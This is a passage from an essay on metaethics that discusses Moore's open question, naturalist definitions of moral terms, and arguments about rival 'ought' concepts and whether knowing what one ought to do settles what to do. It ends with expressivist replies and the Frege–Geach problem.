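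Moore's open question does not undermine these definitions, since Brandt and Railton do not claim to report what people already mean. But they need to show more than that they may define words as they like. They want the new word to serve the same purposes as the old one, and Railton accepts that a revision can be so drastic that it abandons the subject.

Richard Joyce argued in 2001 that people who call an act wrong mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. On naturalist definitions like Railton's, a sufficiently callous person may have no reason to care that his act is wrong. Joyce compares moral words with "witch". There really were women who lived alone and sold herbal remedies, but we say there were no witches, because nobody had magical powers. Joyce likewise thinks that nothing is wrong unless some reasons bind everyone.

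Jackson and Pettit's example of the atom points the other way, since physicists kept the word "atom" after they had split one. Whether reasons that bind everyone are more like the witch's magic or the atom's indivisibility depends on what people would say if they came to believe that there are no such reasons, and they might disagree. David Lewis thought that perhaps nothing strictly deserves the name "value", but that, loosely speaking, the name can go to whatever comes close enough.

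Schroeder would lose less than Railton here. If he is right that some facts are reasons for a person whatever she desires, even the callous man has a reason not to be cruel. Joyce could still object that the man has this reason only because he has some desire or other, so a creature with no desires would have no reasons. But it is hard to believe that the ordinary meaning of "wrong" settles anything about such a creature.

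### What Parfit and the naturalists agreed on

In 2017 Parfit said he had largely settled his differences with Copp. He had aimed the charge of nihilism at naturalists who think there are no non-natural normative facts, he explained, and on Copp's propositional conception of facts there are some. This overstates their agreement. On that conception, the fact that water is H2O also differs from the fact that water is water, but that doesn't mean water contains anything chemists have missed. Copp still believes that natural states of affairs make normative claims true, whereas Parfit compares normative truths to those of arithmetic, which he thinks would be true even if there were no numbers.

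Parfit reached a similar agreement with Railton in the third volume of *On What Matters*, published the same year. Railton had remained a naturalist, but had accepted some further claims and suggested that his widened view was compatible with Parfit's. Parfit agreed, and wrote that the two theories no longer deeply conflicted. Both accepted that some normative truths cannot be restated in non-normative words. Parfit said that these truths required no mysterious additions to the world.

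He still objected to identities like Schroeder's. In the replies in which he welcomed Copp's view, he insisted that counting in favour of an act could not possibly be the same as showing how it would fulfil a desire. He could hold both views because he used "same property" in two senses. In the intensionalist's sense, necessarily equivalent concepts always pick out one property. In a finer sense, which he called pleonastic, saying that something has a property is only another way of making a claim about it. Being the only even prime and being the positive square root of four are then two properties, because the claims differ.

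If we use the finer sense, something close to Moore's second premise is true, since claims that differ enough in meaning will ascribe different properties. But Parfit says that properties in this sense add nothing to what exists, so a naturalist can agree that there are two properties and still hold that normative claims concern nothing outside the natural world. If we use the coarser sense, Parfit can accept that there is one property, provided that the equivalence holds. To refute Schroeder, Parfit would need a sense of "property" in between, fine enough to separate reasons from facts about desires but not so fine that every difference between claims implies a difference in properties.

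## “Ought” and a rival “ought”: whether a true equivalence settles what to do

Suppose utilitarian naturalists are right that being what one ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness, and everyone knows it. Clarke-Doane argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that a question much like Moore's would still be open, because someone who knew that she ought to do something could still wonder whether to do it. Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* presents this as a radical version of Moore's argument. Moore thought people could know every natural fact about a thing and still ask whether it was good. According to the new argument, they could also know that it was good and that they ought to choose it, and still ask what to do.

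The "ought" in this argument is what philosophers call the "ought" of all things considered, not a specifically moral one. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, describe someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, but that the prudent course is to take the money and run. She then asks what, given all this, she ought to do. She already knows what she ought to do morally and prudentially, so she must have another "ought" in mind, the all-things-considered one. If any knowledge of what we ought to do settles what to do, knowledge of this kind should.

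### A people with another “ought”

Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, imagines a people who use the word "ought" as we do, in that they try to do what they "ought" to do and criticise those who don't. But their word applies to different acts, so we can call it "ought-twin". They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good, and we tell them that they ought not to. They agree, but point out that they ought-twin to do it. When we protest that what they ought-twin to do is not what they really ought to do, they agree again, and add that what people ought to do is not what they really ought-twin to do. Nothing they say is false, yet most of us would feel that they were making a terrible mistake.

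Horgan and Timmons told a similar story to show that the two peoples' words mean the same. Eklund instead assumes that the words apply to different acts, and asks what the mistake could be. If we ask which acts are right, the answer trivially favours us, since the right acts are the ones to which our word "right" applies. If the other people ask in their own language, the answer trivially favours them too. Perhaps there is a further question that nobody can put into words. Or perhaps there is nothing more to ask once we know what each word applies to, but then it is hard to see why it matters so much what we ought to do. Eklund argues that the theories of Boyd, Jackson and Copp all allow rival words, and thinks anyone who holds such a theory has to choose between these uncomfortable answers.

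Clarke-Doane thinks there is a further question, which we can express by asking what to do. Suppose that killing one person would save five others, and that in this case we ought to kill the one but ought-twin not to. A traveller who knows everything about both properties still has to decide whether to kill the one. It doesn't help to tell her that she ought to go by what she ought to do, because she also ought-twin to go by what she ought-twin to do. Nor does it help to tell her which property her word "ought" stands for. Even if reference magnetism ensured that everyone's "ought" stood for the same property, that would be a fact about a word and would not settle her decision.

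The argument therefore doesn't depend on how we answer the four questions about "an act is what one ought to do if and only if it maximises happiness". Even if the equivalence were true by meaning, the traveller would learn from it only that she ought to kill the one.

Clarke-Doane's comments on Williamson connect this with an earlier dispute. In 2006, Sharon Street objected to realists like Boyd that another community's word "good" could have stood for a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose "good" was better. Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths, because attitudes help determine which property each word picks out but not which things have that property. He adds that the communities may still disagree about whose word marks the more natural division among things.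 Clarke-Doane accepts all this but thinks the practical problem remains. One community kills the one and the other lets the five die, so for practical purposes they might as well disagree about the facts.

### What a realist could say

Clarke-Doane considers four replies open to a realist. One is that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it, so we should not expect the knowledge to lead to action. But the argument is not about motivation. A smoker who has decided to quit and lights a cigarette anyway has settled what to do and failed to do it, whereas the traveller has not settled what to do. Nor would it help to hold that judging that we ought to do something always gives us some motivation to do it. As Risberg (2023) points out in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, we could still ask whether to act on it.

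A more promising reply is that "ought" marks a real division among things and "ought-twin" does not. Clarke-Doane asks whether marking a real division is itself a normative matter. If it isn't, it seems irrelevant to what to do. He borrows an example from Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's tasty foods all happen to contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. If marking a real division is a normative matter, then it will have a rival too, and the traveller can ask which of the two to follow.

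Realists can answer that the example is unfair, because few people expect taste in food to match anything in reality. Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, describe "schmeasoners", who criticise one another by appeal to schmeasons as we do by appeal to reasons. They compare the schmeasoners to people who classify things as "green if first seen before the year 3000, and otherwise blue", who may say nothing false but whose way of thinking fits the world badly. Enoch and McPherson direct the example at T. M. Scanlon, who holds that there are truths about reasons but tries to avoid heavy metaphysical commitments. They think he cannot say what is wrong with the schmeasoners, but that a more committed realist can say that only the reasoners track the normative structure of reality.

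McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, develops this into what is probably the realist's best reply. Many rivals are harmless, as when a move is legal in one variant of chess and illegal in another. But some normative properties, if they exist, have a special authority over what we do. McPherson thinks it makes no sense to suppose that two properties with this authority conflict, so that we ought to do something and, with equal authority, ought-twin not to. Someone who insists that the two are on a par is therefore denying that anything has such authority, which is a form of nihilism that realists already had to answer.

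McPherson is right that we cannot just stipulate that the two properties are on a par. But a realist still has to give some reason to think that one of them has authority, and this is especially awkward for a naturalist. Maximising happiness and maximising happiness without killing anyone are both ordinary natural properties, and people could live by either. McPherson says that a property with authority might be natural, which seems possible, but we would need to know what about happiness gives the first property an authority the second lacks. Copp tries to answer this by appealing to the problems that all human beings face. The traveller could accept his theory and still wonder whether to care most about those problems.

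The realist might deny that there are any rivals. Williamson could not say this, since he thinks that every normative predicate stands for a property. But Sarah McGrath suggested, in a symposium on *Morality and Mathematics*, that "ought" might be like "conscious". Some philosophers of mind think that there could not be a property very like consciousness but distinct from it. In his 2017 book, Eklund recommends a related view to realists, on which the part a normative word plays in people's lives is enough to determine which acts it applies to, so no two words could play the same part and apply to different acts. McPherson objects that ruling out rivals would not show that reality favours our word. We could invent a connecting word that works like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. No rival could have the same rules, but nobody thinks that reality favours this word.

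Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, argues that even if "ought" had no rivals, we could still ask whether to be guided by normative properties at all. He quotes the expressivist Simon Blackburn, who wrote that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". A passer-by who sees a child drowning needs to know that he is in danger and within reach, but she can decide to save him without knowing that this would be good. Someone who stopped to check would have, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". This example proves less than Clarke-Doane needs, because a woman who jumps in without thinking about goodness has not left it open whether she ought to help. If asked, she would say that she ought to. We may not need to think about what we ought to do in easy cases, but the thought could still settle what to do when we are in doubt.

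### Whether there are two questions

The last reply is that there is no gap to close, because someone who knows what he ought to do, all things considered, has already settled what to do. Distinguishing the two does sound strange in ordinary conversation. Gibbard imagines someone who says he has figured out what he ought to do and has also figured out what to do. We would need some ingenuity to see what distinction he was making.

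Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. If it is a fact that knowledge of what we ought to do settles what to do, there is also a rival relation, settling-twin, and we can ask whether to settle the matter or settle-twin it. If it is instead our commitment, then we settle what to do by that commitment rather than by the knowledge. Settling-twin is hard to take seriously, because we don't choose between ways of settling a question before we settle it. But the dilemma does challenge the realist to explain how merely knowing a fact could amount to making a decision.

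McGrath gives an example of a fact that settles something. If you know that it will rain, that settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane objects that we cannot derive what we *ought* to expect from what will happen, so he doesn't see why what will happen should settle what to expect. This objection is odd coming from him, since he thinks facts about what we ought to do don't settle anything. McGrath seems right about rain. But her example works because believing that it will rain and expecting rain are the same state of mind. To use it as a model, the realist would have to say that believing one ought to do something is the same as intending to do it, which is close to what expressivists say.

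Risberg's argument does not rely on rival concepts, which some philosophers, such as William FitzPatrick, find unintelligible. Suppose that you can prevent great suffering by telling a lie, but that lying is forbidden whatever the consequences. Then you ought to tell the truth, morally and all things considered. You might accept this and tell the truth, accept it and decide to lie anyway, or accept it and be unsure whether to lie. Risberg claims only that the last two reactions make sense. If they do, knowing every truth about what you ought to do does not settle what to do. He concludes that what to do is not a question of fact and has no true answer, and that we answer it by forming an intention.

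The example is hard to interpret because few people believe that lying is always forbidden. When we try to suppose that it is, we may keep relying on our real opinion that the lie is justified, and mistake our doubt about the supposition for doubt about what to do. If we instead supposed that you ought, all things considered, to take the earlier of two trains, hardly anyone would feel that a question remained about what to do. McPherson adds that someone who regularly judged that she ought to go to bed, shrugged and stayed up would seem defective in much the same way as someone who regularly failed to add small numbers correctly. Risberg would say that we can ask whether to be defective in this way, just as we can ask whether to be irrational. He has more trouble explaining why people trying to decide what to do usually ask what they ought to do. He suggests that they may not have noticed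 that there are two questions, or may simply want to do what is right.

### Expressivists and the open question

Expressivists have a simpler explanation, which they first used to explain Moore's own question. McPherson points out that Moore said little about how people could think or know about a non-natural property, and that the practical function of moral words is a natural explanation for the openness of his question. Charles Stevenson argued in 1937 that "good" has a "magnetism", since people who call something good tend to be drawn to it. He thought that someone who knows all the facts about a thing and still asks whether it is good is asking for influence, not for more information. R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* that if "a good picture" just meant a picture with certain features, we could say that a picture had those features but could not commend it for having them.

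Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) gives the most developed version. On his account, to judge that one ought to do something is to plan to do it, and people can plan for situations they will never be in. Someone who thinks Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon plans not to cross it if in Caesar's position. We can carry out a plan only if we can recognise the acts it calls for, and we recognise them by their natural features. So anyone with a complete plan for living must think that some natural property, perhaps a very complicated one, belongs to all and only the acts that people ought to do, and can say that this is the property of being what one ought to do. Gibbard therefore does not posit a non-natural property, and he treats the difference between "ought" and "maximises happiness" as a difference between concepts.

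This explains why Moore's question is open. A belief that an act maximises happiness is not a plan, so someone can have the belief and still be undecided about what to do. Someone who accepts that being what one ought to do is maximising happiness has adopted a plan to maximise happiness, but people can understand the words without adopting the plan. The explanation applies to every natural property, whereas Moore had to test definitions one at a time. It also deals with the traveller. If judging that she ought to kill the one is planning to kill him, she cannot make the judgement and be undecided. Eklund's people have plans that conflict with ours, and we can express that conflict by saying that they ought not to sacrifice the child.

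The main difficulty for expressivists is the Frege–Geach problem, which concerns moral words inside longer sentences:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. According to Gibbard, someone who asserts line 2 expresses a plan not to lie. But someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept line 1, so "lying is wrong" doesn't express that plan there. If the words have different meanings in the two lines, line 3 doesn't follow. Gibbard answers that to accept a sentence is to rule out certain combinations of beliefs and plans. Line 1 rules out combining a plan not to lie with leaving it open to get your brother to lie, so anyone who also accepts line 2 has to accept line 3. This gives the right result, but it assumes that a plan can be inconsistent with its rejection in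 the way a belief is inconsistent with its denial. We can explain why two beliefs are inconsistent by saying they cannot both be true. Gibbard cannot begin with that explanation for plans, and he treats disagreement between them as basic.

Risberg avoids the Frege–Geach problem by being an expressivist only about what to do. He thinks judgements about what we ought to do are beliefs, partly because we can judge something more or less good and also be more or less sure that it is good, whereas a desire varies only in strength. "To lie" isn't a sentence we can put after "if", so an expressivist account of it doesn't raise the problem. But his view leaves a gap between what we ought to do and what to do, a disadvantage that Gibbard's theory doesn't have.

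### Not only a problem for naturalists

Clarke-Doane's argument applies to every view on which a judgement about what we ought to do just states a fact. If killing the one has one non-natural property and sparing him has another, the traveller is no better off. Gibbard asked in 2003 why anyone should promote one non-natural property and oppose another. The argument also applies to the view that wrongness is being contrary to God's commands. Since it applies to non-naturalists' own view too, they cannot use it against naturalists as Moore used his open question argument.

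The argument also doesn't show that any of these views is false. Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that there are truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He denies that this knowledge settles what to do, as realists wanted it to. McGrath suggests that moral theories might have another purpose, that of explaining why the things to do are the things to do. Similarly, linguists don't write down rules of grammar to tell people how to talk. Clarke-Doane replies that ethics would then be no more practical than psychology. This seems a fair description of what would be lost, since people who argue about whether a sheriff may frame an innocent man want to know what to do in such cases and would be disappointed with an explanation that left this open.

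Naturalists can hardly deny that rival properties exist, and it is harder for them to say what gives one of them authority. But they also get some help from the argument. If we could still ask what to do whichever property we identified with being what one ought to do, our being able to ask it is no evidence against any particular identity. When Nadia accepts that framing the innocent man would maximise happiness and still feels that something is unsettled, part of what she feels may be indecision that no fact could remove. But this cannot fully explain her doubt, because she also believes that the sheriff ought not to do it. To explain that belief in the same way, a naturalist has to say that it is partly a plan, and so accept some of what Gibbard says about the concept while keeping the natural property.
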